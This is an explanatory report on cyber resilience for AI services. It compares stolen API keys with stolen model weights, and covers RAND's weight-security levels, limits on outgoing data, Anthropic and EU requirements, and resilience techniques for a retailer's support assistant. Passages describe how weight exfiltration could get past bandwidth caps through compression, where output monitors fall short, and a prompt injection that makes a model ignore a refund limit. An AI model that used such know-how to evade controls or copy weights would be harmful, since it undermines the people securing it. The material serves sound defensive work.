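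Suppose a thief steals the retailer's model key. The permanent loss is $5,000, charges grow by $2,000 an hour, and the retailer takes 48 hours to stop them. That hourly rate is realistic, since the theft from the small Mexican software firm cost about $1,700 an hour. Now suppose a thief steals a developer's model weights instead. The hourly harm and the delay are the same, but the permanent loss is $50 million.

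| | Stolen keys | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss (L) | $5,000 | $50,000,000 |
| Cost of a breach contained in 48 hours | $101,000 | $50,096,000 |
| Cost of a breach contained in 4 hours | $13,000 | $50,008,000 |
| Share of expected loss removed by cutting D from 48 to 4 | 87% | About 0.2% |
| Share of expected loss removed by halving p | 50% | 50% |

The faster response saves $88,000 per breach in both cases, which is most of the retailer's loss but a negligible share of the developer's.

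Given a value for p, each organisation can budget for these measures. If the retailer has a 20% chance of losing a key in a given year, faster containment is worth $17,600 a year and halving the chance is worth $10,100, so the retailer should probably work on its response first. If the developer has a 2% chance of losing its weights, faster containment is worth $1,760 a year and halving the chance is worth about $500,000.

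The formula omits the cost of either improvement. Halving p might be cheap for a company that has never required a second proof of identity at login, and close to impossible for one that already does everything it can think of. The formula also doesn't specify whose losses count. If somebody used stolen weights to build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who have no say in the developer's security budget, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little.

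The retailer could also save money by lowering L. If it deleted conversations after 30 days, an intruder would find a month of them instead of a year. This needs no new security product, though the support team may object.

### RAND's five security levels

The chance of a breach depends heavily on the attacker. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. RAND's summary of the study (2024) puts the chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model at less than 20% for an amateur and more than 80% for the most capable states. These figures are expert judgements about a company with ordinary protection, and the experts agreed much less about states than about amateurs.

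RAND then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, access logs, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights on servers only, physical security keys for access to them |
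| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, no direct reading of weights in ordinary work, approval by two people |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Separate machines for weights, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

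SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND counts a layer as independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. If each of two such layers stopped nine attackers in ten, only one in a hundred would get through both. Layers are hard to keep independent in practice, because an employee with the right permissions may pass several of them during normal work. Layers on one route also don't protect other routes. RAND gives the example of a well-defended system with a second, less secure copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

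The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, spending on prevention does little against those attackers and barely changes the formula's p. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and it offered the levels as a rough guide, not a compliance standard.

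### How the main controls work

The cheapest way to protect weights is to reduce the number of people and machines that can reach them. At SL3, RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and at most 50 should be able to work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 or so could run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much output they can get. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called that unnecessary or unworkable, since researchers need to experiment on models to improve them.

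Strong login checks make each remaining person harder to impersonate. A physical security key has to be present when its owner logs in, so a stolen password is not enough. RAND would require the key again after as little as 60 seconds. Staff may also have no permanent access. In plans that Anthropic (2026) still publishes alongside its safety policy, an employee who needs the weights gives a reason, proves their identity with a hardware device and waits for a colleague to approve temporary access. An intruder with one employee's account would then have to fool or recruit a second person.

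Encrypted weights are only as safe as the key that unlocks them, so the key needs protection too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the chip that runs the model stores the key where the rest of the computer cannot read it. The chip decrypts the weights internally and encrypts whatever leaves, so an intruder who controlled the rest of the computer would see only encrypted data. Commercial chips do not yet provide all of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for part of the protection, and that chip makers' security promises exclude physical attacks.

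Isolation is the strictest measure. Thiergart and colleagues want a network with no outside connections and, within it, "weight enclaves" that run only approved software. Each enclave sits in one building, and large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted disks. These restrictions could rule out training a model across several sites, which they list as an open problem. Isolation suits an unreleased model that a developer keeps for its own research, which is the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. It is less suited to a model that answers the retailer's customers, because that model has to communicate with the internet somehow.

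The remaining control limits how much data can leave. Unlike a login check, it does its work after an intruder has already got in.

### What laboratories and official codes require

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the safety and security measures that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its own label, "ASL-3". They include more than 100 security controls, among them two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. Anthropic designed them mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. In the same month it amended its policy so that the standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, where previously it had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but RAND's experts generally regarded insiders as a significant source of risk.

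Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for any developer whose models could fully automate AI research or replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unilaterally, because a company that paused to improve its security might fall behind less careful ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised under the earlier policy to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The competitive worry is reasonable, but the change leaves the stronger standard as only a recommendation.

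Anthropic has committed to research on unusually ambitious security, and two such projects began in April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The company sensibly keeps some details private to avoid helping attackers, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge progress.

Europe's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, but its security chapter applies only to providers of models that could pose "systemic risk". The chapter might therefore apply to the retailer's provider, but it would not apply to the retailer. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that providers must give their models and physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life, to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. "Adequate" is more open to argument than a RAND level. Providers may also use other means to show that they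 comply with the underlying law, the EU's AI Act. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information or recall models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The leading laboratories are some way from the top of RAND's scale. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below, ratings that ProtoThema attributes to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, says in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) that neither is fully at SL3. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or the more advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached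 the necessary level. OpenAI said it protects its models with several layers of defence, including AI tools.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 into 262 controls that a company could introduce within six to 12 months. SL5 is much further off. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and they acknowledge contributions from the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic. Their March 2026 draft concentrates on buildings and chips because these take years to change. Rosen warns that tighter security could slow AI development, which helps explain why companies hesitate even when they accept the argument for it.

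### The reply that copying takes time

In the stolen-weights case, people who design for resilience can reasonably reply that the formula counts the $50 million as lost as soon as an intruder gets in, when the intruder still has to copy the weights out. Sending a terabyte of weights over a link capped at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. If defenders cut the connection after four hours, the thief has only 18% of the file.

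This changes the result. Suppose that copying starts on entry and that an incomplete copy is worthless. A breach contained in 48 hours still costs $50,096,000, but one contained in four hours costs only $8,000. Faster containment now removes more than 99.9% of the expected loss instead of 0.2%. Anthropic gives a similar reason for limiting its own outgoing data. It expects the limits to become low enough that even an attacker who has "otherwise significantly compromised our systems" would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone notices.

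The reply assumes, among other things, that the cap covers every way out and that the intruder can't lift it. A cap on the network doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, and an intruder with enough control might change a limit set in software. RAND therefore wants the limit built into the hardware at SL4, for example by using cables that can't carry more than the limit.

Another assumption is that the thief has to send the whole terabyte. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the amount to send may be 16 to 100 times smaller than the stored weights, which would cut the 22 hours to less than an hour and a half. RAND had already advised defenders to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look. It also warned that part of a model might be dangerous by itself, so the 18% may have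 some value.

A tighter cap restores the margin. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting outbound data to about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is roughly 13 kilobits per second, nearly 8,000 times slower than the link in the example. Even if the weights were effectively ten times smaller, a full copy would take two years. Thiergart and colleagues favour physical caps because a low enough cap works even if nobody detects the theft.

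But a cap that tight also limits what legitimate users can receive. Thirteen kilobits per second is about 260 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for one researcher but far too little for a data centre with thousands of customers. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) offers a partial solution. Text generally compresses much better than weights, so a provider could compress its answers and set a lower cap.

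With a looser cap, someone has to notice the copying and stop it in time, and METR's intruder had three weeks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining limits on outgoing data with strong identity checks and fast cancellation of access. It also suggests that model servers should send data out only in response to incoming requests. Anthropic's plans include fake weights that should raise an alarm when someone opens them, although many of the experts RAND consulted doubted that such traps work.

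None of this helps much with small files. If the retailer's saved conversations come to one gigabyte, the capped link can carry them in 80 seconds. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, a 2026 paper on monitoring model outputs, similarly concludes that its method could slow the theft of weights but would not stop small secrets from getting out. Some secrets can leak without a network. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give away a valuable research technique. For losses like these, even a faster response will usually come too late, so the retailer's best protection is to keep the intruder out or to have already deleted the conversations.

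## The case for designing on the assumption of a breach

Designers who assume a breach will happen limit what an intruder can copy, because a response may come too late. For example, if a key gives access only to the messages of the customer who is chatting at that moment, an intruder who steals it can't read anyone else's.

The argument for assuming a breach starts from the number of ways into a modern system. Suppose a company has 50, counting its keys, staff accounts and internet-facing programs, and each has a 1% chance of letting an intruder through in a given year. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is about 40% in a year and more than 99% in ten years. The design should therefore limit what intruders can read and change, and how long they can stay. The 1% is invented, and real chances are neither equal nor independent, so the calculation does not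 prove that any particular company will have an intruder. But it does show why excellent security on one entrance does little to reduce the overall risk when there are 49 others.

### From goals to objectives

Ross and colleagues divide their four goals (anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt) into eight objectives, which are specific enough to measure. The last column of the table shows some of their sample measurements, adapted to the online retailer's support assistant.

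| Objective | Meaning | What the retailer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent or avoid | Stop attacks from succeeding | Days taken to install a security fix |
| Prepare | Keep realistic plans for an attack | Time since staff last practised switching off the refund tool |
| Continue | Keep essential work going | Hours in which customers could not get an answer about an order |
| Constrain | Limit the damage | Minutes from the first warning to disconnecting the document store |
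| Reconstitute | Restore as much of the work as possible | Share of restored policies that staff have checked |
| Understand | Know what depends on what, and what state it is in | Share of the assistant's parts that somebody monitors |
| Transform | Change working practices | Share of essential tasks with a written alternative |
| Re-architect | Change the system's design | Number of ways into the system |

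Rebuilding a system is harder than restoring files, because the retailer must decide how far to trust each part it brings back. Ross and colleagues warn that an intruder may exploit the confusion of a recovery to get back in. One of their example measurements is the share of rebuilt parts that are held for a time in a restricted area before returning to normal use.

Ross and colleagues list 14 techniques below the objectives and divide them into 50 narrower approaches. They expect designers to choose among these, since some interfere with each other. It also matters whether a technique still helps against an undetected intruder.

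### Techniques that work against an unnoticed intruder

Ross and colleagues list eight techniques that do not rely on detecting the attack: coordinated protection, deception, diversity, non-persistence, realignment, redundancy, substantiated integrity and unpredictability. They also include parts of privilege restriction, segmentation and dynamic positioning.

Privilege restriction means giving people and programs only the permissions they need. For the assistant, the most useful restriction is probably a refund limit enforced by a separate program. A prompt injection might cause the model to ignore a limit written into its instructions, such as "never refund more than $100", but the separate program never reads the customer's message. It receives an order number and an amount, checks both against the retailer's records and the limit, and sends the money only to the card that paid for the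 order. An intruder with complete control of the model could get only the refunds that this program allows. For larger refunds, the retailer could require approval from two people.

Segmentation divides a system so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. The retailer could keep each customer's conversations in a separate store, which the assistant can read only while that customer is logged in. Fragmentation, an approach within dynamic positioning, spreads information across several places. If the retailer stored names and addresses separately from the text of conversations, an intruder who reached only the text would see customers' complaints, but only the names that customers had typed into the chat.

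Non-persistence means keeping things only for as long as the system needs them. A key that expires after 15 minutes is useless to somebody who finds it in last month's code. Expiry does less to stop an intruder inside the machine that receives new keys, because they can take the next one. So the retailer can also delete its workers (the running copies of the assistant's software) every night and rebuild them from an image (a stored master copy). An intruder who breaks into a worker at a random time then keeps that access for 12 hours on average and 24 at most, even if nobody notices.

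After a rebuild, the intruder can return through the same flaw until somebody fixes it. The image used for the rebuild may also contain malicious code. Ross and colleagues describe attackers who compromise the tools developers use to build software, which lets them insert malicious code without touching the source code. A retailer whose image was built with such tools would reinstall the intruder's code every night. Varying the time of the rebuild makes it harder for an intruder to plan around. This is an example of unpredictability, which Ross and colleagues always combine with another technique.

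Substantiated integrity means checking whether somebody has altered an important part of the system. One tool is a checksum, a short value that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different value. A model's provider can record the checksum of the weights when it approves them and check that it still matches each time it loads them. It has to store the approved value somewhere safe, or an intruder could replace both the weights and the value. A checksum can't detect copying or show whether the approved weights were sound. The retailer does not hold the weights, but it can use checksums on its return policies and test the model by asking it the same 50 questions every morning.

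Redundancy provides spare copies of important parts, and diversity makes the spares different so that one flaw does not affect them all. A second model supplier offers both, so the retailer can switch if the first has to shut down after a breach. Ross and colleagues caution that diversity "can be more apparent than real", because different products often use the same software libraries. The two model suppliers might also rent machines from the same cloud company, or the retailer might keep both suppliers' keys in a single gateway, where one break-in would compromise its access to both.

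Realignment includes removing whatever the system does not need. The assistant does not need the supplier prices in its document store, so deleting them would not make it less useful.

Ross and colleagues classify encryption as deception because the category includes hiding things from an intruder as well as lying to one. They also recommend decoy credentials. The retailer could leave a key in a worker's settings that looks valuable but gives access to nothing. No legitimate program would use the key, so any attempt to use it is a warning. A decoy can therefore help the retailer detect an intrusion it did not already suspect.

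Coordinated protection means layering defences and making sure that they do not undermine one another. It includes running controlled attacks on one's own system. The retailer might learn from such a test that its refund limit applies to each refund but not to the daily total.

### Techniques that depend on detection

Analytic monitoring looks for signs of an attack, and contextual awareness tracks current threats and dependencies. Adaptive response changes the system when something looks wrong, and Ross and colleagues regard it as ineffective without monitoring. The remaining parts of privilege restriction, segmentation and dynamic positioning also respond to warnings by withdrawing permissions, isolating components or moving work elsewhere.

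A warning sign can justify a limited response without proving a breach. If the assistant suddenly requests ten times as many refunds as usual, a program can pass all refunds to staff while somebody investigates. If the alarm is false, refunds are slow for an hour. Switching off the whole assistant would be much more disruptive, so the retailer would need better evidence before doing that automatically.

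Some measures that work even when an intruder goes undetected also make detection harder. Ross and colleagues note that non-persistence may conflict with monitoring. A worker that the retailer deletes at 2 a.m. may contain the only evidence of how an intruder got in. The retailer can avoid losing that evidence by continuously copying the worker's records to separate storage, where the worker has no permission to erase them. Diversity can also make detection harder, because two model suppliers may record requests in different formats, and somebody has to combine them before an odd pattern becomes visible.

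### One stolen key with and without these measures

Suppose an intruder finds a flaw in the program that opens customers' photos of damaged parcels. At 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, the intruder uses the flaw to take over one of the retailer's workers and copies the worker's key.

In a careless design, that key never expires and gives access to everything the assistant uses. The intruder copies the conversations of all 200,000 customers, then changes the return policy so that the assistant stops asking people to send goods back. After sending $20,000 to various cards in 400 refunds of $50, the intruder creates a second key. On Thursday afternoon somebody in accounts notices the refunds and cancels the stolen key, but the intruder returns on Friday with the second one.

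With the restrictive measures, the key expires at 3:15. The intruder still controls the worker and takes each replacement key, but each key gives access only to customers using that worker. If the worker handles 20 customers an hour, the intruder can read about 220 customers' conversations before the rebuild at 2 a.m. The worker has no permission to edit policies or create keys. The refund program sends money only to cards that customers have already used and pays out no more than $2,000 in any 24 hours. The intruder could waste that much of the retailer's money but would have trouble keeping any of it.

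The main attraction of this design is that it has slowed the theft even though nobody has noticed anything so far. But the photograph flaw is still there, and if the intruder comes back after every rebuild for a month, the total could reach about 14,400 customers. That is far fewer than 200,000, but still a serious breach.

The decoy key could end the intrusion sooner. If the intruder tries the decoy at 3:20, an automatic response can cancel the worker's real keys and shut the worker down, after about seven customers' conversations. It can also save a copy of the worker for investigators, who may then find the flaw. An intruder who recognises the decoy will leave it alone, and the retailer will have to rely on the rebuild.

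### NIST's draft guidance for AI systems

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) at NIST apply the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI in their draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. The framework lists outcomes for security teams, such as containing an incident. For each outcome, the draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 and gives short advice on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

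According to the draft, recovery can be as simple as restoring data from a backup, updating some software or changing credentials. In harder cases, an organisation returns to an older version of the system, and in the hardest it may have to retrain the model completely. The retailer rents its model, so it would depend on the provider for retraining. Megas and colleagues also advise regularly testing backups and earlier models, because an old copy may perform worse than it once did as the world changes.

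Investigators need records that ordinary software does not produce. For a model, these include the version of the training data, the training settings and the date of training. Megas and colleagues give collecting these records a priority of 1. The retailer's equivalent would be a record of which model, instructions and policy documents the assistant was using when it gave a particular answer.

Much of the remaining advice on securing AI systems is thin. For six of the eight recovery outcomes, it is essentially that standard cybersecurity practices apply. One of the six is checking restored systems before declaring a return to normal, which is surely among the harder problems with a model. The draft has better advice on this under the use of AI for defence, where Megas and colleagues recommend checking restored models and training data for remaining poisoning (malicious changes to the data)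 and confirming that the model performs as expected. The retailer could sensibly do the same with its assistant.

Megas and colleagues' treatment of containment has the same gap. For defensive AI, they recommend quickly removing a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges. For other AI systems, they write that containment matters more because AI-initiated incidents can move faster than people, but that the methods remain the same. That may be true of disconnecting a machine, but it is less clearly true of an assistant following a planted instruction, because the operator also has to find the document that contains the instruction.

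The guidance is unfinished. NIST (2025) released the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, accepted comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to publish a fuller public draft during 2026. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, shows the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no newer draft. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses there in place of AI. The agency also held three online working sessions in April and May.

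Participants at a meeting in January discussed consistent terminology, worked examples and how to keep the guidance stable over time, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). There has been some progress on terminology. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December.

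### Dividing resources between prevention and recovery

A defender has limited computing power, time, staff attention and freedom to change its systems. Li and Zhu (2025) point out in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* that whatever it uses for prevention is unavailable for recovery. They think that patching and monitoring suit some weaknesses, while others need a system that can rearrange itself or run at a reduced level. They want formal reasoning to settle the balance, but they give no equation for the trade-off.

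Li and Zhu assume that breaches are inevitable and that both attackers and defenders will use AI agents that learn from each other's moves. They also assume that the attacker has an advantage, since it needs to succeed only once. They propose using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. A defender should therefore judge a plan by how well it works after the attacker has adapted to it. If the retailer protects its refund tool, for example, the intruder may turn to the saved conversations, so counting only the money saved on refunds would overstate the plan's value.

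Li and Zhu favour a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a move and another responds. Their example is PenHeal, a system in which one AI agent searches for weaknesses and another chooses fixes within a budget. They report that this coordination produced more effective fixes with less overhead, but they give no figures. They call the fixing agent the leader, even though it acts after seeing the other agent's findings. The example concerns which weaknesses to fix, so it does not show how much to spend on recovery.

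In the expected-loss formula, p × (L + r × D), p is the chance of a breach and the term in brackets is its cost. Cutting either by 10% lowers the expected loss by 10%, so the defender should spend its next dollar on whichever it can cut by the larger percentage.

Suppose the retailer can spend $1,000 on reducing either the chance of a stolen key by a tenth or the time to containment by a fifth. With containment at 48 hours, a breach costs $101,000, of which $96,000 is hourly charges. Cutting the time by a fifth saves $19,200, or 19% of the total, compared with 10% from prevention. This advantage shrinks as containment gets faster. At two and a half hours, the hourly charges equal the $5,000 permanent loss and the two options are equally good, and below that prevention is better.

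This version leaves out how the attacker adapts, which Li and Zhu care about most, but it exposes a problem with their assumption that breaches are inevitable. If that meant a 100% chance of a breach whatever the defender spent, prevention would be worthless and there would be no trade-off. Li and Zhu call security and resilience complementary, so they presumably mean that a breach will happen eventually. In the example of the 50 entrances, halving the chance of a break-in at each one still leaves a 92% chance of at least one over ten years. But it reduces the expected number of break-ins from five to two and a half, which is well worth paying for.

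### Relabelling, weak prevention and extra parts

A sceptic could object that resilience is mostly ordinary security under a new name. Much in the NIST catalogue supports this objection, including encryption, backups, minimal permissions and the replacement of unsupported software. Ross and colleagues draw many of their examples from NIST's existing list of security controls, and they say their higher-level ideas are general enough to apply to a water-powered sawmill. They also accept that two designs can be equally resilient but have radically different capabilities, which makes it hard to say what a buyer of a "resilient" system should expect.

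Defenders of the approach can reply that it changes what a designer asks about each measure. When planning backups, a designer who assumes a breach asks how quickly the retailer can restore its policies, but also whether the intruder was already there when the retailer made the copy. A security team might be content with a monitoring system that catches most intruders, while a resilience engineer wants to know what happens with the ones it misses. Rebuilding healthy workers every night makes little sense as a security measure unless somebody has considered those missed intruders.

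The sceptic is mostly right, though, that the individual measures are not new. Shops were limiting the refunds that junior staff could approve long before anyone wrote about cyber resilience, and a careful security team might adopt every measure in the stolen-key example without using the term. The term is useful if it gets a team to fund measures it would otherwise neglect, but it adds little if the team just renames its backup plan.

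Another worry is that "assume a breach" becomes an excuse for weak prevention. The NIST text does not support this, since preventing attacks is one of its eight objectives and its sample measurements include the number of attempted intrusions stopped at the perimeter. Li and Zhu are less careful. They write that resilience does not replace security, but conclude that it replaces "absolute prevention" as the primary objective. Few security teams promised absolute prevention, so a hurried manager could take this to mean prevention in general and spend less on it.

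A company that has just lost customers' data would probably rather call breaches inevitable than explain why its administrator account lacked two-factor authentication. Designing on the assumption of a breach does not justify that excuse. A good test of the company's sincerity is whether, before the breach, it had limited what an intruder could reach.

The most practical objection is that resilience adds parts that an attacker can target. If the retailer adds a second model supplier, there is another key to steal and another company that may hold customers' questions. Suppose that each supplier is unavailable 1% of the time and has a 2% chance of leaking data in a given year. If their failures are independent, having two suppliers reduces the time without a model from 1% to 0.01%. But if both receive customers' questions, the chance of a leak rises from 2% to almost 4%.

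Ross and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that redundancy can duplicate weaknesses and give intruders more ways in, that intruders can compromise backups, and that badly managed diversity creates risks of its own. They recommend choosing measures selectively. The retailer, for example, could keep the second supplier ready and test it with invented questions, but send it no customer data until the first one fails. This would remove most of the extra risk of a leak for most of the year.

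That solution does not work for every added part. The program that rebuilds the workers can install software on all of them, and the program that issues short-lived keys can create one for any customer's records. An intruder who controlled either program could do more damage than one who stole the original key. The retailer has to protect both with strict logins, very few administrators and a network that outsiders cannot reach, which is perimeter security on a smaller scale.

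## The case for protecting the service first

A retailer could contain an intruder completely and still leave its customers without refunds for a week. People who put the service first therefore decide in advance how much disruption customers can bear, then choose defences and fallbacks that keep disruption below that limit. Financial regulators call this approach operational resilience, and UK regulators have written it into their rules for banks and insurers.

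Protecting the service first is attractive because the condition of the machines can be a poor guide to how well the service is working. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) describes a simulated attack that cut a military system's performance by half but had no significant effect on its missions. Conversely, a support assistant may run on healthy servers while it gives customers a false return policy.

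### Impact tolerances

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks after customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. Under the PRA's *Operational Resilience Requirements*, a firm must identify its important business services, set an impact tolerance for each and make sure it can stay within that tolerance. The FCA (2021) defines an impact tolerance as the "maximum tolerable level of disruption" to a service, beyond which clients could suffer intolerable harm or the financial system could be at risk. A tolerance must include a length of time and any other relevant measures.

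A tolerance is different from a target. A bank might aim to restore card payments within ten minutes but set its tolerance at two hours, because customers start getting stranded at petrol stations after that. One service may also need two limits, because the FCA's limit depends on harm to clients and markets, while the PRA's depends on the firm's own safety or, for the largest firms, the stability of the financial system.

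These rules do not cover the online retailer, but it could use the same method. It might decide that customers can go eight hours without answers and three days without refunds.

The PRA's *Operational Resilience* (2021) then requires a firm to show that it could stay within its tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The exercise assumes that something has already gone wrong. Much of the resulting plan will be the same whether the cause was a stolen key, a flood or a bad software update, which helps a retailer that cannot predict how an intruder will get in. The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2021) lists abilities close to the four verbs in NIST's definition of cyber resilience, including prevention, but applies them to all disruption, not only attacks.

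The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2024) also requires firms to document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service depends on, and to understand the parts that a supplier provides.

### Shelby's five steps for AI

Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, extends this method to AI. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that most AI governance is about whether a model is trustworthy, meaning safe, fair, well documented and properly overseen. A bank could meet all those standards and still depend on a single provider, with no way to carry on if that provider failed. Shelby adds that different teams tend to manage trustworthiness and resilience and rarely share a register, but gives no figures for how common this is.

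The proposed framework has five steps.

1. List every AI component behind each important service. This includes AI inside purchased software, which firms often overlook because a supplier or a project team added it without telling whoever keeps the register.
2. Classify each component by how critical it is and how easily the firm could do without it.
3. Extend the impact tolerance to cover correct answers as well as available ones.
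4. Provide a fallback, which is a reduced, manual or alternative way to deliver the service, and practise using it.
5. Add up the firm's dependence on each provider. The retailer's assistant, its fraud checks and its staff's writing tools might all run on one company's models, so that a single failure would stop all three.

The second step uses a matrix of criticality, which Shelby treats as high or low, and substitutability, which has three classes. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider in acceptable time. It is degradable if the firm could revert to something simpler, such as staff or fixed rules, and stay within its tolerance. It is irreducible if there is no workable alternative. Components that are both critical and irreducible belong in Tier 1, which Shelby calls the "danger zone".

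Shelby puts a bank's customer-service assistant in Tier 2 because the bank in the example keeps a contact centre with enough staff to take over. The retailer's assistant would also go in Tier 2 if the retailer kept a contact centre with enough staff. Some of the retailer's other uses of AI might not belong in that tier.

| Use of AI | Criticality | Without it | Tier and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
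| Screening refunds for fraud, with a model trained on the retailer's own records | High | Nobody kept the old rules (irreducible) | Tier 1: tell the board, and write a simple set of rules to fall back on |
| Answering customers' questions | High | Staff answer more slowly (degradable) | Tier 2: keep the staff, and practise the handover |
| Sorting complaints by theme for a monthly report, with a custom model | Low | No report (irreducible) | Tier 3: check that nothing important starts to depend on it |
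| Suggesting products at the end of a chat | Low | Another model could do it (substitutable) | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring |

The exercise is useful even at this level of detail. The fraud model gets less attention than the assistant because customers never see it, but the retailer would have more trouble replacing it.

Shelby's framework is still a proposal. Its three worked examples are stylised, and Shelby reports no trial at a real firm, so nobody yet knows whether firms that use it recover better than firms that don't. The classification also depends on judgement, so two managers could disagree about whether complaint reports are critical. Shelby suggests a numerical score for substitutability as future work.

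### Silent degradation

The third step deals with silent degradation, in which a service keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. Ordinary monitoring can miss this failure. Shelby's example is a model that decides on credit applications. As the bank starts to serve a new kind of customer, the model's decisions about those customers become less and less accurate. The model still scores every application within the time allowed, so the bank never breaches a tolerance that covers only hours of unavailability.

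This kind of degradation can happen without an attacker, for instance when a provider changes the model a service runs on. An intruder can also cause it deliberately by editing the retailer's return policy.

Shelby recommends monitoring whether the inputs have changed and testing the outputs against questions with known answers. The retailer's 50 test questions each morning would do some of this. The test would almost certainly catch the problem if 30% of all answers were wrong at random, but if only 2% were wrong, all 50 answers would still be correct 36% of the time. If an intruder changed only the policy on returned laptops, the test would miss it unless one of the questions covered that policy.

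The retailer also has to decide beforehand how many wrong answers count as a failure, or the staff on duty will have to argue about it during the incident. Shelby acknowledges that this monitoring is much harder for a rented model, because the customer can't see inside it and the provider may change the version without notice.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if the firm still employs people who can do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay good at it. Otherwise, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the component as irreducible, however the register classifies it.

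Suppose the retailer receives 1,200 questions a day, or 50 an hour on average, and keeps five support staff on each shift who can each answer six an hour. They can handle 60% of the questions if the assistant fails. After the assistant works well for a year, a manager cuts each shift to two people. The register still lists "staff take over" as the fallback, but staff can now handle only 24% of the questions. The retailer's position is much worse even though the assistant hasn't changed. Shelby warns about the same temptation at the bank, where cutting the contact centre would push the assistant towards Tier 1 without anyone noticing.

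An unpractised plan is a weak control, though a list of who to call at 3 a.m. saves time even if nobody has rehearsed it. A firm that counts on a fallback to stay within a tolerance needs to know how much work the fallback can handle, and the only reliable way to find out is to try it.

The retailer could switch off the assistant for an hour on a quiet morning and compare the staff's work with their usual standard. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) offers two ways to score such a test. One is to divide people's performance after their AI help becomes unreliable by their performance beforehand. The other is to record how long they take to return to a set fraction of their earlier performance. A chess experiment in the paper used 90%, but it had only ten trials after the change in which to observe a recovery.

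Unlike a power cut, an attack can also corrupt the information staff rely on. If they look up return policies in the document store that the intruder has altered, they will repeat the assistant's false answers, so they need a separate copy of the policies.

### Scoring a disrupted day

Researchers often measure resilience with a single number, which is the average over a period of actual performance divided by normal performance:

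score = average over the period of (actual performance ÷ normal performance)

A service scores 1 if it works normally throughout, 0 if it is down throughout, and somewhere in between if it provides partial service. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, regard this acceptance of limited degradation as one difference between resilience and fault tolerance.

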